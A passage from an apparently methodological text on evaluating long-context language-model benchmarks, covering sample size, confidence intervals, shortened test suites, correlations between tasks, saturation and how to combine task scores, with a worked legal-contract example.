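The cap of 500 items in *ZeroSCROLLS* is a reasonable compromise for comparing models on a single task. Seven of its ten tasks reach the cap, but one of those seven, which asks models to put chapter summaries in order, uses only 125 books. Shaham and colleagues shuffled each book's summaries in four ways to make 500 items. If the correlation ρ between scores on versions of the same book is 0.5, the 500 items give an average score only as precise as 200 independent items would.

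*LongBench* usually has 200 items per dataset, which is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a 5-point gap on one dataset is weak evidence that one model is better. The average over its many datasets is more precise.

An and colleagues say they put diversity and quality ahead of quantity, and they checked every sample by hand. Checking makes each item more trustworthy but doesn't reduce sampling error. Four of their summarisation tasks have only 11 to 13 items, which is enough to show examples of a model's work but hardly enough to rank models. The largest task has 269 questions on 15 lectures. If ρ is just 0.1, a score on that task is as precise as one from 100 independent questions.

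*LongBench v2* can detect overall differences of about 6 points between models. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that its size may make results less stable. They also advise comparing different models within a length range, not one model across ranges, because some tasks are concentrated at certain lengths. o1-preview's 4-point lead over people is smaller than the unpaired margin of about 6 points. Pairing might not narrow that margin much, because people and models probably find different questions hard.

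*LongBench Pro* bases its overall score on the most items, but Chen and colleagues divided those 1,500 items so that each combination of task, language and length has only five. One right-or-wrong answer therefore changes a combination's score by 20 points. The design gives every length the same mix of tasks and works well for overall comparisons, but it can't show, for example, whether a model is worse at finding contradictions in Chinese at 256k than at 128k.

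Even the results for whole lengths are less certain than they look. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 2.73 points lower at 256k than at 8k, with 250 items at each length. If each item were scored as either right or wrong, the margin of error on this difference would be about ±7.8 points, so the true loss could be as large as 10 points. This weakens the conclusion that length is no longer a challenge for the best models.

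### Confidence intervals in ATLAS

The items at a single length in *ATLAS* can show only large differences, but each component combines up to eight lengths. In two components, MRCR and AA-LCR (a set of questions on several documents), several items share the same base text. For these, Huang and colleagues estimate the variance of the mean from the totals for each text:

$$\hat v=\frac{K\,(d_1^2+d_2^2+\cdots+d_K^2)}{(K-1)\,n^2}$$

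K is the number of texts, n is the total number of questions, and d_k is the model's total score on text k minus the total it would have if it scored its overall average on every question. Suppose a model answers five questions on each of four texts and gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 right. Its average is 50%, so the expected score is 2.5 per text. The values of d_k are then 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5, and their squares sum to 17. The variance is 4/3 × 17/400, or 0.057, and the standard error is 23.8 points. The ordinary formula gives less than half that, 11.2 points.

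Huang and colleagues calculate the variance of a component's length-weighted score by squaring each length's weight, multiplying the square by the variance at that length and adding up the results. The 512K and 1M levels have 63% of the weight, so they contribute most of the variance. With 100 items at each of eight lengths, a component has 800 items, but if accuracy is 50% at every length, its score is only as precise as one from 394 equally weighted items. The margin of error is ±4.9 points, compared with ±3.5 if all 800 items had equal weight.

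This calculation assumes that items at different lengths are independent. They may not be in the question-answering component, because the team made five of its eight levels by removing passages from its 1M collection. If the same questions appear at several lengths, their scores are correlated and the published intervals are too narrow.

### MiniLongBench

Long-context suites are expensive enough that two teams have tried to shrink one. Huang, Ling and colleagues cut *LongBench* from 4,750 items to 237, which reduced the average cost to 4.5%. They chose the items like this:

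1. Convert the text of each item into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compress the list to ten numbers.
2. Adjust these numbers to fit a record of which items 20 models had answered well.
3. Group similar items into 237 clusters and keep the one at the centre of each.

The method predicts a new model's score on the full suite from its pattern of results on the 237 items. Across more than 60 models, the predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking. Ranking the models directly by their scores on the 237 items gave 0.95.

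These correlations are high partly because the models vary so much in ability. They range from OPT-30B, which has a context window of only 2,000 tokens, to DeepSeek-V3, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. Models of similar ability are harder to separate. For example, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B both average 0.42 out of 1 on the direct scores.

Results for parts of the suite are less reliable, because each dataset keeps only 4 to 26 items. The predicted scores can also hide unusual failures. Qwen2.5-14B has a predicted score of 0.66 on code completion, but it scored 0.01 on the 49 remaining code items. The high prediction seems to come from the model's results on other tasks.

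Such errors are a greater risk for new models. The 20 models used to choose the items had at most about 9 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of which questions separate the best current models. The team also found that the result depended strongly on which models were used. Anyone using the short version should report the direct scores beside the predictions, and occasionally run a new model on the full suite to check whether the predictions still match its scores there.

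Huang, Ling and colleagues say that random samples of 5% often preserve the ranking but vary too much to be dependable. Their results also make random samples look better than they are, because the team analysed only the best 7,500 of 10,000 samples. Still, a random sample has one advantage for testing a new model, because its margin of error doesn't depend on how earlier models behaved. With 237 independent items, that margin would be about ±6.4 points.

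### ATLAS-Lite

Huang and colleagues shortened *ATLAS* by removing lengths instead of items. ATLAS-Lite keeps only the 128K level, along with the mixed set of realistic questions. The team also tried other combinations:

| Lengths kept | Cost | Rank correlation with full suite | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K only (ATLAS-Lite) | 14.5% | 0.977 | 4 |
| 8K and 128K | 14.8% | 0.969 | 4 |
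| 8K to 128K | 19.9% | 0.976 | 4 |
| 256K only | 20.2% | 0.987 | 3 |
| All except 1M | 54.5% | 0.997 | 1 |

Adding shorter lengths didn't improve the match, presumably because they have little weight in the full score. With ATLAS-Lite, 21 of the 26 models moved by at most one place in the ranking, and three moved by four places.

The team prefers the 128K version partly because it has the highest "efficiency", defined as the rank correlation divided by the relative cost. This ratio is a poor guide, since a test with a relative cost of 1% and a correlation of only 0.5 would score far higher. The 256K version may be worth the extra cost to someone who cares about inputs longer than 128K.

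The correlations also overstate how well a short test would predict the results of a full test with new items. Both versions include the same realistic questions and 128K items, so any luck on those items affects both rankings in the same way.

Huang and colleagues recommend ATLAS-Lite for screening new models, detecting regressions during development and choosing candidates for a full test, but not for published results. It can't detect a collapse beyond 128K. Researchers will most want to test new models that handle long inputs differently from the existing 26, but those are also the models it is most likely to misplace. It can also miss small regressions, since most of its components have 100 items at 128K, too few to reliably detect a change smaller than about 14 points.

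### Numbers for the contract suite

Suppose the designer wants to detect a 5-point difference between two models, which takes an effective sample of about 785 items. With the mix of lengths in the lawyers' work, contracts average 18,500 tokens, and two lawyers need about two hours in total to read one. If each question then takes them 20 minutes and ρ is 0.2, the options are:

| Questions per contract | Contracts | Questions | Lawyers' hours |
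|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 785 | 1,830 |
| 5 | 283 | 1,413 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 220 | 2,198 | 1,170 |
| 20 | 188 | 3,768 | 1,630 |

Five questions per contract is the cheapest option. It needs only about 26 million input tokens per model, so this suite is limited more by the lawyers' time than by the cost of running it. If 1,040 hours are too many, the designer can settle for detecting a larger difference of 10 points, which takes a quarter of the contracts and time.

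A random sample of 283 contracts would include only about 14 near 70K tokens. The margin of error for those would be roughly ±16 points, too wide to support a separate score for the longest contracts. Including 35 of them would reduce the margin to about ±10 points. The designer can then weight each length by its real share of the lawyers' work when calculating the average, so that the added long contracts don't distort it.

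## Comparing tasks and combining their scores

Once the contract suite has enough items, the designer has to decide whether each task is worth running and how to summarise each model's scores. If two tasks always rank models in the same order, a buyer learns little more from running both than from running one. Rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are.

### Rank correlation with five models

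For n models without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tasks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the scores and ranks of five models in *HELMET* at 128K tokens:

| Model | Re-ranking | Questions on retrieved passages | Synthetic recall |
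|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 59.7 (1st) | 71.1 (1st) | 91.0 (3rd) |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 50.0 (2nd) | 70.2 (2nd) | 99.9 (1st) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.2 (3rd) | 68.0 (3rd) | 89.6 (5th) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5 (4th) | 56.2 (5th) | 90.7 (4th) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 (5th) | 59.5 (4th) | 95.2 (2nd) |

Re-ranking and retrieved passages differ only in the order of the two Llama models, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For re-ranking and synthetic recall, the squared differences add up to 18 and the correlation is 0.1. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, since two unrelated tasks would have a correlation of 0.9 or more by chance about 4% of the time.

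### Which tasks predict the others

Yen and colleagues calculated these correlations for 35 instruction-trained models at 128K tokens. Scores on the original needle test had a correlation of 0.8 or less with every realistic category. The average score on *RULER*, which adds harder needles, variable tracking and word counts, had a correlation below 0.85 with each category. Scores on synthetic tasks predicted scores on realistic ones better when the haystack contained other needles instead of unrelated essays.

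Questions on retrieved passages were better predictors than the synthetic tasks. Scores on HotpotQA, whose questions need two Wikipedia passages, were almost linearly related to scores on questions about whole novels. Yen and colleagues recommend the retrieved-passage tasks for quick checks during development because they predict well, are easy to run and work with base models.

Scores for answering with citations and learning from many examples correlated poorly with scores in the other categories. Scores on the two citation datasets also correlated poorly with each other, so their average may not measure a single skill.

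Yen and colleagues are a little harsh in calling simple synthetic tasks poor predictors. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two tasks with a rank correlation of 0.8 agree on about 80% of pairs of models, which is enough to reject a very weak model. But the disagreements are mostly between models of similar ability, which a buyer is likely to be comparing. With 35 models, a measured correlation of 0.8 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.9, so a small difference between two predictors is weak evidence that one is better.

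### Newer models in ATLAS

Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2026 with 26 models and seven dimensions, again at 128K tokens. The average correlation between dimensions was 0.64, and six of the 21 pairs had correlations below 0.5. They conclude that the dimensions are broad rather than redundant.

However, all six low correlations involve code. Code correlates at 0.07 with retrieval and 0.17 with multi-step reasoning, neither distinguishable from zero. The correlations among the other six dimensions range from 0.69 to 0.87 and average 0.78. The results therefore support a separate code score much more strongly than separate scores for, for example, aggregation and memory, which correlate at 0.87.

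The team also compared the average score on the three basic operations with the average on four applications: question answering, learning from examples, code and memory. The two averages shared 61% of their variance. A straight-line prediction of a model's application average from its basic average would typically be off by about 7 points.

For some models the mismatch is much larger. Kimi-K2.6, whose ranks on the two groups differ by 12 places, scored 35.6 on retrieval but 95.2 on learning from examples. Qwen3.6-Plus came first on retrieval but 18th on question answering and 22nd on code, so its retrieval score would have been a poor guide for someone choosing a coding assistant.

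### Why correlated tasks may use different abilities

Two tasks can rank models similarly even if they don't need the same skill. Larger models with more training tend to be better at most tasks, and a model that cannot handle 128K tokens will do badly on any task of that length. Answer format can also affect several tasks at once. Claude-3.5-Sonnet often left out the citations, rankings and category labels that *HELMET* required, which lowered its scores on three otherwise different tasks.

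Published 128K scores for 22 models in *HELMET* make it possible to check how much the correlations depend on models that break down. The table compares all 22 with the 14 that scored at least 80 on synthetic recall:

| Pair of tasks | All 22 models | 14 models with good recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall and re-ranking | 0.62 | −0.05 |
| Retrieved passages and re-ranking | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Among models that can do the recall task, a higher recall score doesn't predict a higher re-ranking score. The correlation of 0.62 came mainly from weak models such as Mistral-Nemo, which scored 14.6 on recall and 0 on re-ranking. Removing weak models tends to reduce any correlation, so the −0.05 among the remaining 14 models doesn't prove that the tasks have nothing in common. But retrieved passages remained a good predictor for those 14 models, which supports the recommendation to use retrieved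 passages.

The correlation between two tasks can also change with the choice of models. In *HELMET*, learning from examples correlated less with the other tasks, and Mistral-Nemo scored 84.0 on it despite poor recall. *ATLAS* tested different models on an extended but very similar version of the task, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 with every dimension except code.

To show that two tasks depend on the same ability, a designer would have to change that ability in a model and see whether both scores change, for example by training the model further on retrieval alone. A correlation between the scores is enough for replacing one task with another that is easier to run, but the designer should check the correlation again with each new generation of models.

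### Saturation

A task is saturated when nearly all the models of interest score close to the maximum. A saturated task can't rank those models, however important the skill it tests. When Yen and colleagues ran the needle test on six leading models at 128K tokens, five scored 100. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 45.3, although it had the second-best *HELMET* average of the six. When most models are tied, a correlation depends heavily on one or two unusual results like this.

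A task that every model fails is just as uninformative. In the same team's run of nine ∞Bench tasks, all 14 models scored 0.0 on a long calculation, and every model except the four small Llama 3.2 versions scored at least 99.5 on two simple retrieval tasks. Three of the nine scores in the average were therefore effectively the same for all the stronger models.

New models can saturate a test quickly. AA-LCR's questions require combining information from several documents totaling 10K to 100K tokens. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, reported scores from 14.0% to 69.3% at the test's launch. The leaders in Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* are Kimi K3 (88.7%), Step 5 Preview (88.3%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (86.3%). The new version corrected some answer keys, so the rise isn't purely due to better models.

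Scores near the top of several long-context tests look like this. Those for *LongBench v2* come from *ATLAS*, which averages it with AA-LCR:

| Test | Leading scores |
|---|---|
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Kimi K3 88.7, Step 5 Preview 88.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro 86.3 |
| *LongBench v2* and AA-LCR, averaged | Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview 73.4, GPT-5.2 72.6, GPT-5.5 72.5 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles, 256K–512K | GPT-6 Astra 100.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.5 |
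| MRCR v2, eight needles, 512K–1M | GPT-6 Astra 96.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8 |
| GraphWalks search, over 128K | Claude Mythos Preview 80.0, Claude Opus 4.6 61.5, GPT-5.5 45.4 |
| GDP.pdf | GPT-6 Astra 33.2, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2, Claude Fable 5.1 26.2 |
| MLCR-AA pass rate | Claude Fable 5.2 43.9, GPT-6 Astra 41.7, Claude Sonnet 5.5 41.7 |

AA-LCR no longer separates the top models. First and third place differ by only two or three of its roughly 100 questions. None of the top three models is from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models led Artificial Analysis's overall index in September 2026.

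When *LongBench v2* appeared, the best model that Bai and colleagues tested scored only 4 points higher than people, but the best models now pass it comfortably. In *ATLAS*, the top seven models are within 2.7 points of each other on the average of LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, and each has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. That average still separates strong models from weak ones, but we can't use it to tell which is best.

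MRCR is saturated for the strongest model up to 512K tokens. Beyond that length, the 22.5-point gap between OpenAI's two models shows that the test can still measure progress. Designers can keep it useful by concentrating on the longest inputs or adding more needles. The scores in the table come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives no MRCR results for other companies' models.

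GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between nodes. In the search version, the model has to return every node a certain number of steps from a starting node. LLM Stats' leaderboard page *Graphwalks BFS >128k* shows gaps of 16 to 18.5 points between its top three models. These are the clearest differences between companies in the table, but all three models predate the autumn 2026 releases, and newer ones may have caught up.

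A test may fail to separate the leading models even when all of them score low. GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index in September, has 100 professional documents with a total of 4,592 pages. An answer has to meet all its criteria, which average about 13 per document. The best score is only 33.2%, but with 100 documents, a lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests models on long, fragmented medical records. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest completeness score, 64.8%, so the best model depends on which measure the reader considers more important. Models still have plenty of room to improve on this benchmark.

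A saturated task that users depend on can stay in the suite as a minimum requirement.

### What an average conceals

Even in an unweighted average, the designer's choice of what to include gives each task a weight. In *ATLAS*, the 100 AA-LCR questions make up half of one of the three categories, so they have about a sixth of the total weight when the category scores are equal. The 1,043 code items together have only a twelfth, so one AA-LCR question counts about 20 times as much as the average code item.

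If models differ by 50 points on one task and 5 on another, the first task will largely determine their order in the combined score, even with equal weights. At 128K tokens, the standard deviation across the 26 models was 23.9 points for learning from examples and 8.9 for code. Scoring one standard deviation above the mean therefore adds 6.0 points to a model's application average if the task is learning from examples, and 2.2 if it is code.

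One extreme score can reverse how two models rank on average. On the nine ∞Bench tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.7 and the larger Llama-3.1-70B averaged 43.7. The larger model was better on five tasks and tied on two, but it scored only 2.6 on looking up a key, where the smaller one scored 55.0. Without that task, the larger model would lead by 48.9 to 45.6. Yen and colleagues cite the reversal as a reason to doubt ∞Bench, but it could reflect a real weakness of the larger model in exact lookup. The average alone doesn't identify that weakness.

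### Rescaling by a trivial baseline

Tasks also differ in the score that a trivial method can reach. In *SCROLLS*, always giving the most common label for each statement scored 66.0 on contract inference, because the same 17 statements recur in every contract. Always choosing the most common option scored 25.2 on the multiple-choice questions in QuALITY, and copying the start of the text scored only 1.5 on questions about books and film scripts.

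A designer can convert each score to the share of the possible improvement over the floor:

$$s' = 100\times\frac{s-f}{c-f}$$

Here s is the model's score, f is the floor and c is the ceiling, usually 100. A contract score of 77.4 looks strong, but it is only 11.4 points above the floor out of a possible 34, so the rescaled score is 33.5. The table applies this to BART, which read 1,024 tokens, and the Longformer, which read up to 16,384:

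| Dataset | Floor | BART | Longformer | BART, rescaled | Longformer, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 25.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
| TV episodes | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Meetings | 6.4 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| Scientific papers | 3.4 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| Books and film scripts | 1.5 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| QuALITY | 25.2 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
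| Contract inference | 66.0 | 77.4 | 71.5 | 33.5 | 16.2 |
| Average | 19.35 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 13.2 | 12.1 |

The original averages are nearly equal, with the Longformer just ahead. After rescaling, BART leads by about a point.

The new ranking depends mostly on contract inference. BART's lead there grows from 5.9 points to 17.4, because dividing by the remaining 34 points nearly triples any difference. Without that dataset, the Longformer would lead 11.4 to 9.9. Rescaling enlarges sampling error in the same way, so designers should rescale the confidence intervals too.

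Benchmark designers also have to choose the ceiling for each task, since even people don't score 100. *SCROLLS* reports human agreement of 60.9 on scientific papers, 58.7 on books and film scripts, and 93.5 on QuALITY. Using these figures as ceilings raises the averages to 17.0 for BART and 16.2 for the Longformer. The models stay in the same order, and their averages rise only because the ceilings are lower.

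Rescaled scores are easier to compare across tasks, but they are less familiar and depend on the choice of baseline. For example, a model that had learned to guess answers from the wording of the questions would beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, without reading the document. A designer should publish the raw scores, the baseline scores and the rescaling method so that others can recalculate with a different baseline.

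### Arithmetic and harmonic means

An ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, lets a strength in one category make up for an equal weakness in another. The harmonic mean of three scores, which Huang and colleagues use for their overall score, is

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}+\frac{1}{x_3}}$$

Suppose one model scores 80 in every category and another scores 100, 100 and 40:

| Category scores | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
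|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100, 100, 40 | 80 | 66.7 | 40 |

The harmonic mean is lower for the second model because low scores have large reciprocals. Raising its score of 40 by one point would increase the harmonic mean by about 0.92 points, while lowering one of the 100s by one point would reduce it by only 0.15. Either change would shift the arithmetic mean by a third of a point.

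This suits a system that needs all three abilities in every job. If a model has to find a clause, interpret it and cite it correctly, a serious weakness in one step spoils the result. It is less suitable for a team with three separate uses, which could choose a different model for each.

In *ATLAS*, most models ranked about the same whether their scores were combined by arithmetic or harmonic mean. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.995. At 128K, the model whose rank changed most was Kimi-Linear-48B, which scored 63.5, 47.8 and 29.4 in the three categories. It ranked 24th by the harmonic mean and would have ranked 21st by the arithmetic mean.

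The harmonic mean has two weaknesses that a designer should check for. First, it gives the most influence to the category with the lowest scores, which may simply contain the hardest questions. If every model scores between 30 and 40 in one category and around 90 in the other two, the hard category will largely decide the ranking. Second, a model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25 instead of zero, which reduces the penalty for its weakness. Rescaling the scores first so that guessing earns zero avoids this, but a model at chance level in one category then gets an overall score of zero, and a model below chance gets a negative category score, which the harmonic mean can't handle.

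A harmonic mean across categories also gives no extra weight to weaknesses within a category. At lengths up to 128K, GPT-5.2 scored 41.4 on code and 44.7 on memory. Huang and colleagues combine these with two stronger results by an arithmetic mean, which gives an unremarkable application score of 64.3, and only that score enters the harmonic mean.

### When to leave out the overall score

An overall score is useful for tracking versions of one model or making a first selection from dozens, but much less useful when models have different strengths and readers have different needs. In *HELMET* at 128K tokens, GPT-4o averaged 64.8 and Gemini-1.5-Pro 64.4, but Gemini was 9.7 points better at re-ranking and GPT-4o was 6.9 points better at learning from examples. A reader who needs a model for either task would learn more from the scores on that task than from the averages.

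Designers can test how stable an overall ranking is by changing the weights or leaving out one task at a time. Removing any one of the seven dimensions from *ATLAS* left the ranking similar, with a correlation of at least 0.96. An individual model's position can still change substantially, however. Removing retrieval moved one model by six places at 128K.

Benchmark designers should also withhold a combined score when models have been tested on different tasks or document lengths, since their averages measure different things. If a failure is unacceptable, such as missing a filing deadline, a pass mark for that task is better than an average, where high scores on other tasks can make up for it.

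### Combining the contract scores

Suppose two models get these results on the contract suite, with guessing as the floor:

| Task | Floor | Model A | Model B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the liability clause | 2 | 90 | 84 | 89.8 | 83.7 |
| Label a statement | 33 | 72 | 66 | 58.2 | 49.3 |
| Count the payments due | 5 | 40 | 55 | 36.8 | 52.6 |
| Arithmetic mean | | 67.3 | 68.3 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
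| Harmonic mean | | 60.0 | 66.3 | 54.1 | 58.5 |

The arithmetic means are too close to choose between the models, but B has the higher harmonic mean because it scored better on payments. Neither mean accounts for how often the lawyers do each task.

Model A is 6 points better at finding clauses and labelling statements, and B is 15 points better at counting payments. If c is the share of the weight given to counting, A has the higher weighted average when 6(1 − c) is greater than 15c, or when c is below about 29%. The designer should publish the three scores with this threshold, so that a firm that mostly looks up clauses can choose A and one that mostly checks payment schedules can choose B. The second firm's lawyers would still have to check the counts, because B scores only 55 on that task.
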